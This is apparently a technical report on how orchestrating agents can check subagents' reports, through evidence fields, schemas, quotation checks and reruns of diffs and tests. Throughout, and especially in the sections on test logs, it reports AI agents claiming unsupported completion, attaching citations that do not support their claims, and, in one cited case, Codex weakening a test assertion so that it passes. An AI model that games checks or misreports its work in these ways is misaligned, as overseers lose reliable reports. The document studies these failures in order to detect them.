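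They divide tools into observers (such as database queries and sensors), computations (such as sorting and filtering), and generators (such as language models). Only observers and computations produce observations. Their argument is conceptual, with no experiments, but it gives orchestrators a useful rule. An orchestrator that reads a report has observed only that the worker made a claim. It has to open the evidence to observe the claimed fact. If it passes the claim on without opening the evidence, it should keep the worker's status and pointer, and name the worker as the source.

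Romanchuk and Bondar would grade everything from a generator as weak, which seems too strict for a report with good pointers. The test log behind claim 4 came from running the tests, and the orchestrator can read it without relying on the worker's account.

### Can a model label its own statements?

A status is itself a claim by the worker, and models are bad at the closely related task of reporting what they relied on for an answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave models trivia questions along with a user's suggested answer, and asked them to finish with a line naming whatever they had relied on. To find out whether the suggestion mattered, they asked each question four more times without it. They counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, but at most once in the four attempts without it. They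 counted it as non-influential if the model saw the suggestion and gave a different answer, or if it gave the suggested answer in at least three of the four attempts without it.

Zhou and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of influential suggestions that a model acknowledged and the share of non-influential ones that it left out. Eleven frontier models scored between 0.50, which is the score for guessing, and 0.66. Nine of them acknowledged only 1% to 31% of the influential suggestions. GPT-5 mini acknowledged 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

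Training helped a great deal. Zhou and colleagues corrected the "relied on" lines in four open models' own answers and trained the models on the result, which gave scores of 0.85 to 0.90. When they instead trained a model to report the influence in its reasoning, its accuracy was 0.74 there but stayed at 0.50 in the final answer, which is normally all an orchestrator sees.

Citations can mislead in a similar way. *Cited but Unused* (2026) replaced the relevant fact in every passage given to a model, so any answer that gave the original fact must have come from the model's memory. Four models with more than 1.5 billion parameters put citations on 89% to 100% of these answers, about as often as on answers that did come from the passages, so readers could infer almost nothing about an answer's source from the presence of a citation. Answers from memory were uncommon (35 of 425 for Qwen2.5-7B),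 and the Qwen models in the test are small and old.

Both experiments test what caused an answer, which an outsider can find out only by changing the input and running the model again. An "observed" label in a report is easier to check if it means that a stored tool result shows the claim, because the orchestrator can open that result. The definition of "observed" should therefore refer to the stored result, not to how the worker believes it knows the claim.

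Admissions of failure may need less checking than claims of success. In *AgentSWE*, all nine unsupported reports claimed completion, while the record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. This is weak evidence, because even if one in ten such admissions were wrong, a sample of 21 would contain no errors about one time in nine. But it suggests that an orchestrator short of time should accept statements marked "not checked" and check those marked "observed".

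### Borderline cases and hedging

Almost every observation involves some interpretation. In one report that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent claimed that `npm install` had created `package-lock.json`. The transcript showed that the file was missing beforehand and that the installation succeeded in the same folder. The human annotators accepted the claim because the command normally creates this file, but the automatic detector rejected it because the agent had never checked for the file afterward.

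By the strict definition, the detector was correct and the status should be "inferred". But if an orchestrator requires a separate check of every routine side effect, many of those checks will find nothing. It makes more sense to let the worker infer these side effects, state the basis ("installation succeeded"), and check only if a later step depends on the file.

A worker can also avoid false claims by claiming very little. One agent reported adding a tooltip in seven places, but for one of them, a chart button, it had added only the supporting code. Yang and colleagues would have the agent keep its claim about the other six and flag the button as incomplete. Withdrawing the whole claim would also remove the error, but the orchestrator might then send another worker to redo the finished work.

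ODNI's eighth standard tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgments just to reduce the risk of being wrong. But the rubric did not always encourage this. One rater told Marcoci and colleagues that a report lost marks for explaining a probability wrongly, yet scored "fair" if it gave no explanation. An orchestrator that penalizes false claims and ignores missing ones gives its workers the same incentive to leave claims out.

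### Asking for evidence in the prompt

The simplest way to get such a report is to ask for it. Anthropic says isolating a subtask works best when there are clear criteria for what to extract. UT Austin teaches students to write delegation prompts with the same four parts as the briefs in Anthropic's research system. One sample replaces a request to research a subject and "tell me what matters" with a request for at most five claims from official sources, each with its web address and the exact supporting passage. It also limits the subagent to three sources.

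For the running example, the prompt might be:

> Replace `send_batch()` with `submit_batch()` throughout the repository. Run the full test suite after your last edit. Find out when the vendor will remove the old function, and quote the vendor's notice. Return one entry per claim, with all six fields. Write "observed" only if a saved tool result shows the claim, and give that result's path. If you could not check something, write "not checked" and explain why. Do not edit the tests. Stop after 30 minutes and report what you have.

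Permission to write "not checked" matters because agents hid failures more often when Guo and colleagues required a fixed answer format. UT Austin likewise treats a partial result as valid if it states exactly what remains.

### What a schema can enforce

A worker may ignore the prompt, so the harness can also enforce a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields a report must have and the values they may take. UT Austin's sample report, or "receipt", has fields for status, claim, evidence, the commands the worker ran, open questions and the path to a longer document. The recipient can reject a receipt that lacks evidence before using any more model time on it. The sample has one status for the whole report, but a status for each claim is better because most reports with a false claim also contain sound ones.

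A schema can require that:

- every claim has all six fields
- the status is one of the three permitted values
- an "observed" claim has at least one evidence item
- an "inferred" claim names the claims or evidence it rests on
- a file pointer has a path and, where needed, a line number.

A report schema cannot ensure that the contents are true. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) illustrates this with a one-line function that accepts any report containing the text "tests: pass", whether that text summarizes a real test run or the agent simply wrote it. A longer schema has the same limitation, because an agent that has run no tests can still supply a status of "observed" and a plausible path to a log.

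A subagent's pointer can be sincere, complete and specific and still send the orchestrator to the wrong place. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) checked ten announcements of code fixes on a platform where many agents work together. Eight gave enough detail for somebody else to check, and four of those eight failed the check at the stated location. In all four cases the code did exist somewhere. Two fixes were in a different file, one was in a file of the same name in another directory, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own negative verdict on the fourth. This breakdown points to a milder problem than the one Lei and Lei infer, which is that a fix may not exist. The ten announcements all came from one account that Lei and Lei ran, so they can't establish how often pointers are wrong.

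### Fixing the evidence before work starts

With the prompt and schema described so far, the worker still decides whether its evidence is good enough. *PRIME* (Precommitted Rules for Inference from Minimal Evidence; Khosravi and Huo, 2026) takes that decision away from the worker. Before an agent checks anything, the system fixes which combinations of results, called evidence routes, will justify each conclusion.

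Suppose a company accepts a report of a software vulnerability for investigation if it has a description and either a severity rating with a reviewed advisory, or a link to a published advisory. These are two routes to the same conclusion. PRIME then works as follows:

1. The system stores the routes and a digital fingerprint of them, so that nobody can relax the rules after a check fails.
2. The agent requests checks, and separate software runs them and records each result in a ledger as true, false or unknown.
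3. When the agent wants to report a conclusion, the software refuses unless the ledger completes a route.
4. If a route fails, the software points the agent to checks that could still complete another one. In a further version, it runs them itself when the agent stops too early.
5. The software writes the final answer from a template that lists the conclusion and its supporting checks.

Let *z* be the ledger, and let the conclusions be ordered from weak to strong. The conclusions that PRIME permits are

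Auth(*z*) = { *c* : *z* completes a route to *c* or to a stronger conclusion }.

Khosravi and Huo tested this on 480 tasks built from public records of software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. The main model was Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024. An agent that could see the routes and its own ledger, but was free to ignore them, still reported an unsupported conclusion in 26.7% of tasks. In 67 tasks, the ledger already showed a failed check on every route to the conclusion. A basic agent without this information had a lower rate, 13.0%, partly because it reached a conclusion much less often.

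With PRIME, the rate was zero. The design guarantees this, because the benchmark scores conclusions by the same rules that PRIME enforces and the checks return the true values. The effect on usefulness is more informative:

| Version | Unsupported conclusions | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the rules and ledger, no enforcement | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| PRIME refuses unsupported conclusions | 0% | 30.1 |
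| PRIME also suggests further checks | 0% | 45.5 |
| PRIME also runs the remaining checks | 0% | 59.2 |

The score credits the strongest supported conclusion the agent reports, and the highest possible score on these tasks is 59.2. The agent was less useful with refusal alone than with no enforcement, because it stopped at weak conclusions. An orchestrator that rejects a report for lack of evidence should therefore also tell the worker what evidence would be enough.

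Khosravi and Huo stress that "authorization is not truth". If the software works as designed, the remaining errors obey

P(false conclusion) ≤ P(wrong rules) + P(wrong entry in the ledger).

One experiment tested the effect of wrong entries by replacing some of PRIME's exact checks with a language model's judgment of a text. PRIME then reported unsupported conclusions in 4.6% of 240 tasks, no better than the 4.2% for the agent without enforcement. Requiring a second judgment to agree with the first reduced this to 0.8%, but added 1.2 model calls per task and made PRIME slightly less useful. The experiment with judged entries is closer to most research work, where the orchestrator needs to know what a passage means as well as whether a field is filled.

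Wrong rules caused errors when a model wrote the routes from the US regulation on reporting clinical trial results. On 1,999 registered trials, 70 conclusions were stronger than an independent tracker supported. Of these, 55 involved deadline-extending certifications that the generated rules had left out.

The `send_batch()` job could go wrong in the same way. An orchestrator that fixed its evidence in advance would probably accept a text search with no results as proof that no uses remained, because it would not yet know about line 88 of `dispatch.py`, which the worker finds only by doing the job. Evidence fixed in advance suits claims that the orchestrator can foresee, such as that the tests pass, but the report still needs a field where the worker can explain why that evidence is not enough.

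## How can quotations and links be checked?

The fifth claim in the worker's report, that the vendor plans to remove `send_batch()` in March 2027, rests on one sentence from a web page. An integrity check tests whether that sentence is on the page, and a support check tests whether it establishes the claim. Ordinary code can do the integrity check in milliseconds, but the support check takes judgment. When a quotation from a good model fails, it usually fails the support check.

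*Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2026) asked 14 models to answer 222 medical questions from four clinical guidelines and to support every claim with a word-for-word quotation. Claude Opus 5 attached a genuine quotation to 98.0% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1% of the claims, or about 43% in two repeat runs. GPT-5 mini had the highest share of fully supported claims, at 78.3%.

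### From link to verdict

| Step | Who can do it | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fetch the cited page or open the stored copy | Code | The source exists |
| 2. Even out spaces and punctuation | Code | Nothing yet, but it prevents false alarms |
| 3. Find the quotation | Code | The quotation is genuine |
| 4. Read the text around it | Code extracts it, a model or person reads it | What the quotation refers to |
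| 5. Compare it with the claim | A model or person | Whether the claim follows |

In the example, the worker saved the vendor's notice as `reports/notice.html`, so the code can open that file instead of visiting the website. The saved copy is also better evidence of what the worker read than the live page. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, likewise took source documents from the agents' logs, which avoided paywalls, changing pages and differences between download programs.

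If the worker sent only a link, the code has to request the page. A refusal is weak evidence that the link is dead, because many websites block automated visitors. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked such refusals with browser software and found that 99.7% of the pages were live.

The page and the quotation may differ in ways that don't matter, such as curly versus straight quotation marks. Zhang and colleagues' code standardizes both texts by unifying quotation marks and dashes, collapsing runs of spaces, removing reference numbers and ignoring capitalization. An orchestrator checking quotations about software should preserve capitalization, because `send_batch` and `Send_Batch` can be different functions.

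An exact match after this step shows that the quotation is genuine, but looser matches are less reliable. Zhang and colleagues also accept a quotation with an ellipsis if its pieces appear in the source in the right order. A worker could then join "Version 5.0" from one paragraph to "removes send_batch()" from another, so it is safer to require a separate quotation for each piece.

Fuzzy matching is even riskier. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses the novelty of research papers, accepts a quotation if its confidence score exceeds 0.6. The underlying measure of similarity is 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching words and *T* is the total number of words in both texts. If a model copies a nine-word sentence but gets the year wrong, eight words still match and the similarity is 16/18, or 0.89. Fuzzy matching can help find the passage a model meant, but the code should replace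 the model's wording with the original.

The quoted sentence, "Version 5.0, planned for March 2027, removes send_batch()", appears under the heading "Standard edition", which is the edition the repository uses. "Planned" in the notice also matches "plans" in the claim. The orchestrator can therefore accept the claim.

### A genuine quotation about another version

Suppose the vendor also sells a long-term support edition, described further down the same notice, and the worker had reported this instead:

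```
CLAIM     The vendor plans to remove send_batch() in March 2029.
EVIDENCE  "We plan to remove send_batch() in March 2029."
          Saved page: reports/notice.html
```

The quotation matches the page character for character, so it passes the integrity check. But it comes from the section on the long-term support edition. A company that relied on the quotation would think it had two more years, and part of its program would stop working after an upgrade in 2027.

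A checker can't find the mistake from the quotation alone. It also needs the heading above the quotation, which names the edition, and the repository's list of dependencies, which shows the edition in use. An orchestrator that asks a second model to judge whether a quotation supports a claim should therefore send it both, along with the surrounding section and the relevant facts about the task.

### How "Actions with Receipts" separates integrity from support

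Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, build this separation into the evidence. Their software writes a receipt for each claim, which contains:

- the exact position of the claim in the agent's answer
- the source document, with the position and text of the supporting passage
- the version of the source, and whether the agent had permission to read it
- a fingerprint of the agent's recorded actions, in order, up to the answer.

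The fingerprint is a short code computed from the record, and any change to the record changes the code. The software also computes a joint fingerprint that ties all the parts together. This prevents someone from taking a genuine citation and a genuine log and attaching them to a claim that came from neither. A receipt passes the integrity check only if five tests all succeed:

V<sub>int</sub> = V<sub>emit</sub> ∧ V<sub>source</sub> ∧ V<sub>trace</sub> ∧ V<sub>joint</sub> ∧ V<sub>state</sub>

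The integrity check tests the claim's place in the answer, the source text, the order of actions, the joint fingerprint, and the version of the source. A separate result, V<sub>sup</sub>, covers whether the source supports the claim, so a receipt can pass the integrity check even when the claim is unsupported.

Hu and colleagues tried 1,280 substitutions, such as moving a receipt to a different run or replacing the source with another version. The integrity check detected 1,275 of them (99.6%). They also tested a simpler system that stored a citation and an action log under the same run number. Because nothing tied the claim to these records, the simpler system caught only 23% of the cases in which a receipt was moved to a different claim, compared with 99% for the full receipt.

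Another test used 16 valid receipts, each corrupted in nine ways, for instance by altering the quotation or reordering the log. The check rejected all 144 corrupted versions. The test then paired each of the 16 receipts with a misleading claim that shared words with its source. A simple lexical rule meant to judge whether the source supported the claim accepted all 16.

The rule accepts a claim if at least half of its distinct words appear in the source passage. It would misjudge both claims about the removal date. The correct claim, about March 2027, has nine distinct words, but only three ("March", "2027" and "send_batch") appear in its quotation, since "plans" and "planned" do not count as a match. The rule therefore rejects it. The claim about March 2029 is wrong, but six of its nine distinct words appear in its quotation, so the rule accepts it.

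If an orchestrator can open the saved page, it can get much of the benefit of a receipt by searching the text for the quotation. Receipts are more useful when a report passes between organizations, or when somebody reviews a decision months later. They depend on trustworthy recording software, so some systems use signed records of tool calls.

### How well do automatic support checks work?

Hu and colleagues also compared stronger support checks on 384 pairs of claims and passages. In half of the pairs, the passage did not support the claim. Two people labeled each pair independently, and a third resolved their disagreements.

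| Check | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Valid receipt, no support check | 93.8% | 1.0% |
| Lexical rule | 32.3% | 11.5% |
| Entailment model | 14.6% | 13.0% |
| Language model as judge | 12.0% | 11.5% |
| Lexical rule with conflict guard | 7.3% | 14.6% |

An entailment model is a smaller model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. The conflict guard is ordinary code that requires every number, name and date in the claim to appear in the passage, and rejects pairs of opposites such as "before" and "after". It takes 0.23 milliseconds, compared with 0.73 seconds for the language model. It accepted 9.4% of unsupported claims on kinds of wording that Hu and colleagues had kept out of its development, still fewer than the 12.5% the language model accepted.

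The guard cannot replace a reader, though. It includes the lexical rule, so it would still reject the correct removal date. It would probably accept the wrong date, because the function name and the date both match. It makes sense for code to flag mismatched numbers and dates, and for a model that can see the context to decide.

The checking model will mainly need to find the part of a claim that its quotation doesn't support. Zhang and colleagues found that quotations rarely contradicted the claims or had nothing to do with them, and 97.7% of Opus 5's claims had at least partial support. In one answer, the model advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended the aspirin without mentioning when to start. Such additions accounted for 347 of the 401 cases in which Opus 5's quotations didn't fully support its claims.

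Most of the others exaggerated the strength of a recommendation or the breadth of the group it applied to. A worker would exaggerate strength by turning "planned for March 2027" into "will definitely disappear in March 2027". The claim about 2029 exaggerates scope because it applies a statement about one edition to the whole product.

Partial support is often easy to repair. When another model searched the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, it found enough missing evidence to raise the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. An orchestrator should ask for another quotation before discarding a partly supported claim. It can also ask for shorter claims. Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59% of its cited claims of under 25 words, but only 28% of those with 35 words or more. Length was only part of the problem, since GPT-5.4 did better at every length.

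These figures depend on a language model's verdicts. On a sample of 70 claims, the model agreed with two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, although both annotators co-wrote the study.

### How often do research agents' citations fail?

Benchmarks such as ALCE (2023) tested models' citations before long research reports became common. *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) credits ALCE with some of the first automated evidence that those citations were often deficient. Recent studies cover deep-research agents, which search the web and write long reports. These agents' citations fail in several ways, and each kind of failure needs a different remedy.

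**Invented sources and dead links.** A broken link may point to a page that has disappeared or to one that never existed. Rao and colleagues looked up broken links in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted a link as dead if the archive had a copy and as invented if it did not. Across ten systems, mostly from 2025, 3% to 13% of links were invented and up to 7% were dead. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research had the highest rate of invented links (13.3%). For OpenAI's deep-research agent, 3.5% of links were invented and 6.6% were dead.

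Rao and colleagues count a real page as invented if the archive never saved it, so some of their rates of invention could be too high, even though they describe them as lower bounds. *ReportBench* (2025) includes a clear case of invention, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro supported a statement about counting bus passengers from video with a web address that did not exist.

Broken links are fairly easy to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave models a link-checking tool, the share of links that failed fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. With a weak worker, the harness should run the check itself and reject the report if a link fails.

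**Real sources that do not support the claim** are a much larger problem. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on research questions. For the 11 frontier models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were relevant, but the sources supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the cited claims.

When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to information overload, although longer searches may also lead agents to make harder claims. If overload is the cause, it is another reason to give each worker only a few sources.

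The scoring may be somewhat harsh. If several sentences come before one citation, Onweller and colleagues apply the citation to all of them, including any it was not meant to cover.

A checker that follows links will never examine unsupported claims that have no citation. Hirsch and colleagues instead have a model take each sentence that needs a citation and search everything the agent received for supporting text. If there is none, they count the sentence as a hallucination, whether or not it has a citation. If there is support but the citation is missing or incomplete, they count a citation mistake.

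They applied this to three open-source research systems. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in final reports by Nvidia's AI-Q and 11% of those by MS-Agent; the rest were citation mistakes. In TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. So a missing citation is weak evidence that a claim is false. The orchestrator should first have the worker's sources searched for support, and drop the claim only if none is found.

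In the same study, 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports began with the orchestrator, not with the agents that reported to it. Checking every quotation as it reached the orchestrator would not have prevented those errors, so the final report needs the same checks.

### Should the quotation come before or after the answer?

A worker can save quotations as it reads, or it can write its answer first and look for citations afterward. Anthropic's research system does its systematic search for citations afterward. This can find support for claims that would otherwise have no citation, but the search looks for text that resembles the claim, which may not be the text the claim came from.

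Hirsch and colleagues' results favor saving quotations early. In AI-Q, only 3.8% of the snippets copied from single documents had lost important context. The notes in which research agents combined several documents had mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences. Hirsch and colleagues then changed what the orchestrator received, replacing the notes with snippets from the pages they cited. This is close to a direct test of an evidence-carrying report:

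| What the orchestrator received | Claims supported by their citations | Citations that support their claim | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research agents' notes | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets from the cited pages | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |

The test covered 50 questions, and the standard errors for the first column are about four points, so that gain could be partly luck. Adding one instruction to the orchestrator, "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations", raised the same figure to 69.6%.

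*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citations written together with the answer and citations added afterward, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. On a fact-checking dataset, citations written with the answer scored 94% for correctness but covered only 27% of the sources they should have included. Citations added afterward scored 75% for correctness and covered 74% of those sources. Neither method saved passages during reading, so the study doesn't test that approach.

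Adding citations later can also make them more precise within a document but less likely to point to the right document. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026), matching a Qwen model's citations to the closest passages raised its score for locating the exact passage from 6 to 24 out of 100, but its score for finding the right documents fell from 58 to 49.

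The two approaches work well together. The worker can save quotations as it reads, and a later pass can look for claims that still lack them. The report should mark citations found in the later pass, because they show only that support exists, not that the worker relied on it.

### Should the model type the quotation?

A model can change a quotation when it types it out, though the strongest models rarely do. In Zhang and colleagues' test, all of Opus 5's quotations passed the matching rules, and 99.5% were exact copies. But only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations and 66.2% of GPT-4.1 mini's passed. Orchestrators often delegate to smaller, cheaper models, so altered quotations are a bigger problem for subagents than Opus 5's results suggest.

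The alternative is to let the model choose a passage and have software copy it. Willison credits the developer Matt Yeung with an early version, called Deterministic Quoting. Anthropic now offers this approach as a feature of its API, which splits the supplied documents into sentences and passes them to Claude. Anthropic's *Citations* explains that the model then outputs a reference in a standard format, and software turns this into the quoted text and its location. The location is a range of characters for plain text, but only a range of pages for a PDF.

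Anthropic guaranteed in an earlier version of its documentation that these citations contain valid pointers to the supplied documents. It also reported that the feature was significantly more likely to cite the most relevant passages than a prompt asking for quotations. Quotations also cost less because the copied text doesn't count as output tokens.

The feature almost eliminates invented quotations, but it does not check whether a quotation supports the claim it is cited for. It would copy the sentence about March 2029 exactly, but it might leave out the heading that identifies the edition, because the heading and the sentence can be separate passages.

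Anthropic warns that a prompt asking for only JSON, a common format for structured data, may produce few or no citations. This is awkward for an orchestrator that wants reports in a fixed schema. Anthropic suggests asking for one line per field and having software build the structured version. Even then, Anthropic does not guarantee a citation for every field, so the software has to check for missing ones. The citations feature also doesn't cover images or scanned PDFs without extractable text, and it is not available in Managed Agents.

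A harness can do something similar without this feature by numbering the sentences of every page it saves, having the worker cite sentences by number, and inserting the quoted text itself.

### Selective quotation, changed pages and weak sources

A worker can mislead with a genuine quotation by leaving out the sentence after it. If the notice continued "Customers on annual contracts keep send_batch() until 2028", the quotation about March 2027 would still be accurate, but the claim might be wrong for this company. Snippets copied automatically can also lose necessary context, as 3.8% did in AI-Q and 6.4% did in MS-Agent.

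The harness should send the whole paragraph and its heading with each quotation, because a quotation alone can omit an exception. Code can also list every other sentence on the page that mentions `send_batch()`. A model can read these quickly, and they are likely to include any exception on that page. An exception could still be on another page, so the brief should also require the worker to report any evidence against its claim.

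A page can also change after the worker reads it. The vendor might postpone the removal to June 2027 and edit the notice. The saved copy would still show that the worker quoted it correctly, but the claim would be out of date. The orchestrator should keep the copy with its date and fetch the live page again before it acts on the claim. If the two differ, it should repeat the support check on the new text. In Hu and colleagues' tests, 189 of 190 outdated documents were rejected because receipts recorded the source's version. Such a check requires knowing which version is current, which a saved copy alone does not show.

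A source can support a claim and still be wrong. A forum post that reads "they're removing send_batch() in March 2027" would pass every step of the check, even if its author was guessing. Models differ in how often they link to such sources. In Rao and colleagues' study, Reddit accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links but less than 1% of the other models' links.

For a removal date, the orchestrator can require a page on the vendor's website, and code can check the address. If the worker finds only a forum post, it should report the claim as "a forum user wrote that the vendor will remove the function in March 2027". The post supports that claim, and the orchestrator can decide whether to look for a better source. For other questions, such as whether programmers are having trouble with `submit_batch()`, the forum might be a better source than the vendor.

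## How can diffs, test logs and command outputs be checked?

Claims 1 to 4 in the worker's report are about code, and they rest on a diff, a search result and a test log. The orchestrator can reproduce this evidence by comparing the two commits, repeating the search or rerunning the tests. That shows whether a result is genuine, but not whether it supports the claim. In several of the sessions that Yang and colleagues examined, the agent had a genuine result from the wrong version or the wrong place.

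### What each kind of evidence establishes

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Diff | Which lines changed | Which lines should have changed but didn't, and whether the new code works |
| Search result | Where a piece of text appears | Other spellings, and names that the program assembles while running |
| Exit code | How a command ended | What the command checked |
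| Log | What the command printed | Whether the output is complete, and which version of the code produced it |
| Rerun | Whether the result recurs | Whether the check covers the claim |

A diff is the natural evidence for claim 1, that the worker replaced 14 calls in six files. The orchestrator should generate its own diff from commits `4e1b7c2` and `9fa03d1` instead of using the worker's copy, since this normally takes less than a second. Code can then count the replaced calls and list the files. If the list includes a seventh file or a test file, the worker needs to explain why.

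*Verify what the agent did, not what it said it did*, part of a practitioner's guide to Claude Code, describes an agent that reports moving three call sites to a new helper function, removing an old import and passing the tests. But `git diff --stat` lists four changed files. The guide treats the fourth as a warning sign, although its name suggests it may be where the agent removed the import. The orchestrator could notice the fourth file from the list, but would have to read the changed lines to learn why it changed.

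A diff also can't show that an edit has any effect. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent raised a service's default query limit from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the serious findings. But the page still requested 100 results at a time, which overrode the new default. The diff would have confirmed the edit. To find the problem, a checker would have had to read the code that calls the service.

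Searches can mislead the checker as well as the worker. In the guide's other example, an agent reports that the function `legacyAuthorize` has 17 call sites, all in one folder, and a search of the wider source folder finds 23 matching lines. The guide suggests that the agent missed call sites spelled with a capital L, but the guide's own search is also case-sensitive, so it could not have found them. The six extra lines might be calls in other folders, comments or imports.

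An exit code is the number a program returns when it ends, and zero conventionally means success. Software can read it without interpreting any text, but it contains very little information. A change recorded in *Agent IDE*, a modified copy of the source code of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes failed builds that often showed only "Exit 101" and the path to a log, so developers had to search for the failed test. If a test command sends its output through a second program, such as one that saves it to a file, the shell usually returns the second program's exit code. That code can be zero even when the tests fail, because the output was saved successfully. The same change also addresses this common problem.

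A log contains much more, such as the number of skipped tests, but it has to be complete, unlike the linter output that one agent filtered down to a summary line. For claim 4, the log should include the exact command, the commit, the start time, the exit code and the full output. A log saved by the harness is much better evidence, because a worker can write a convincing log without running anything.

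### From a pasted log to a clean rerun

| Check, from weakest to strongest | Cost | Problems it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Read the log lines pasted into the report | A few tokens | A claim that its own evidence contradicts |
| Open the log that the harness saved | More tokens | Invented, shortened or filtered output |
| Compare the commit in the log with the delivered commit | Almost nothing | A result from another version |
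| Read the diff between the two commits | Tokens for each changed line | Unrequested edits and altered tests |
| Rerun the command in the worker's folder | The running time of the tests | A result that doesn't recur |
| Rerun it on the named commit in a clean environment | Running time plus setup | Reliance on leftover files and settings |

A clean environment is a fresh copy of the commit with its dependencies installed from scratch. The worker's own folder may contain files the worker never committed or libraries it installed by hand. Suppose the worker upgraded the vendor's library to version 4.2 but didn't update the repository's dependency list, which still names an older version without `submit_batch()`. The tests would pass in the worker's folder but fail in a clean environment.

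To check claim 4 of the `send_batch()` job, the orchestrator would install commit `9fa03d1` in a clean environment, run the full suite and compare the result with the claimed 412 passed, 0 failed and 9 skipped. If the counts match, the claim is sound. But the rerun would skip the same nine tests, and it wouldn't settle claim 3, which depends on the live settings.

Quick checks, such as comparing two commit identifiers, are still worthwhile when a clean rerun is possible. If the worker tested the wrong commit and the orchestrator reruns the tests on that same commit, it will repeat the mistake and use much more compute than the comparison would.

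### Weakened, incomplete and unstable tests

A worker can make a failing test pass by changing the test. Easton's *Codex Test-Driven Development* (2026) describes a case in which Codex reports "all tests passed" without giving the command or naming the tests. The diff shows that one test used to require a result equal to 42 and now requires only a "truthy" one. In JavaScript, every value is truthy except zero, empty text and a few others, so a wrong answer of 41 would pass. Rerunning the altered test would not reveal the error.

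The orchestrator can guard against this by running the test files from the starting commit against the new code. It can also check that the suite had 421 tests before the job, the same total as in the worker's log, including skipped tests. If the job requires changes to the tests, someone has to read those changes.

Even unaltered tests may not cover the condition that matters. In a database job from Yang and colleagues' collection, the agent had to give newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests comparing indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete." But the tests did not check what happened when a table already had a key made up of several columns. In that case, the code stopped before it added any missing indexes. An orchestrator could have caught this by asking which test covered each condition in the task.

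Some tests are unstable, which means that they sometimes pass and sometimes fail on the same code. A test might depend on a time limit that a busy machine exceeds, for instance. If a test fails with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the chance that it passes *n* times in a row is

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

A test that fails one time in ten will pass five times in a row 59% of the time. The orchestrator would need to run it 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. If a worker reruns a test until it passes, even a test that fails half the time will pass within five runs 97% of the time. The worker should therefore report how many times it ran the tests and the result of each run.

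A single failed rerun doesn't prove that the worker's claim was false. If each test in a suite of 412 failed at random once in a thousand runs, 34% of full suite runs would include a failure. The orchestrator should rerun the failed test on both the old and the new commit before it rejects the work.

### Genuine evidence, wrong claim

In Yang and colleagues' collection, the agent that pushed to the wrong repository, the one that relied on an old health check, and a third that reported on a merged pull request all had real evidence.

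| What the agent reported | Real evidence | Question that would have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| "Done" on a pull request | 225 passing tests and a successful push | Which commit does the pull request now point to? |
| Production is "deployed and healthy" | A healthy result from the live service | Which commit did that result describe? |
| A fix is "already on that PR" | A successful push to the pull request's branch | Does the merged version contain the fix? |

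In the case with 225 tests, the pull request tracked a branch in the contributor's fork, which is a separate copy of the repository, but the agent had created a new branch in the main repository. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts. The agent then tried a different branch name, which didn't change the pull request either, and only later discovered that it was using the wrong repository. Rerunning the tests would not have helped, because the code they tested was correct.

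The health result showed the older commit, so the agent's records already contradicted its report. A few lines of code could have compared that commit with the one the agent had just pushed.

The merged pull request is harder to check. The agent pushed a fix to the right branch, but the pull request had merged more than an hour before the agent created the fix. The orchestrator therefore had to check whether the merged version contained the fix, because the branch did. Git can check whether one commit is part of another's history, but if a project combines a pull request's commits into a new one when merging, the orchestrator has to compare the contents instead.

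All three questions test whether the evidence is about the same thing as the claim. In the `send_batch()` job, the orchestrator should check directly in the repository that the branch it is going to merge points to `9fa03d1`. A line in the worker's log reporting a successful push is not enough.

### Ten fixes that agents had declared done

Lei and Lei automated a simple check of this kind for the ten announced fixes they drew from 179 announcements made over six weeks. For each fix, a program searched the named file for the promised protection, such as a check on user input. Six fixes passed and four failed.

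With only ten claims, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate runs from 12% to 74%, and even this assumes that the claims are typical of a larger group. Lei and Lei also did the checking themselves.

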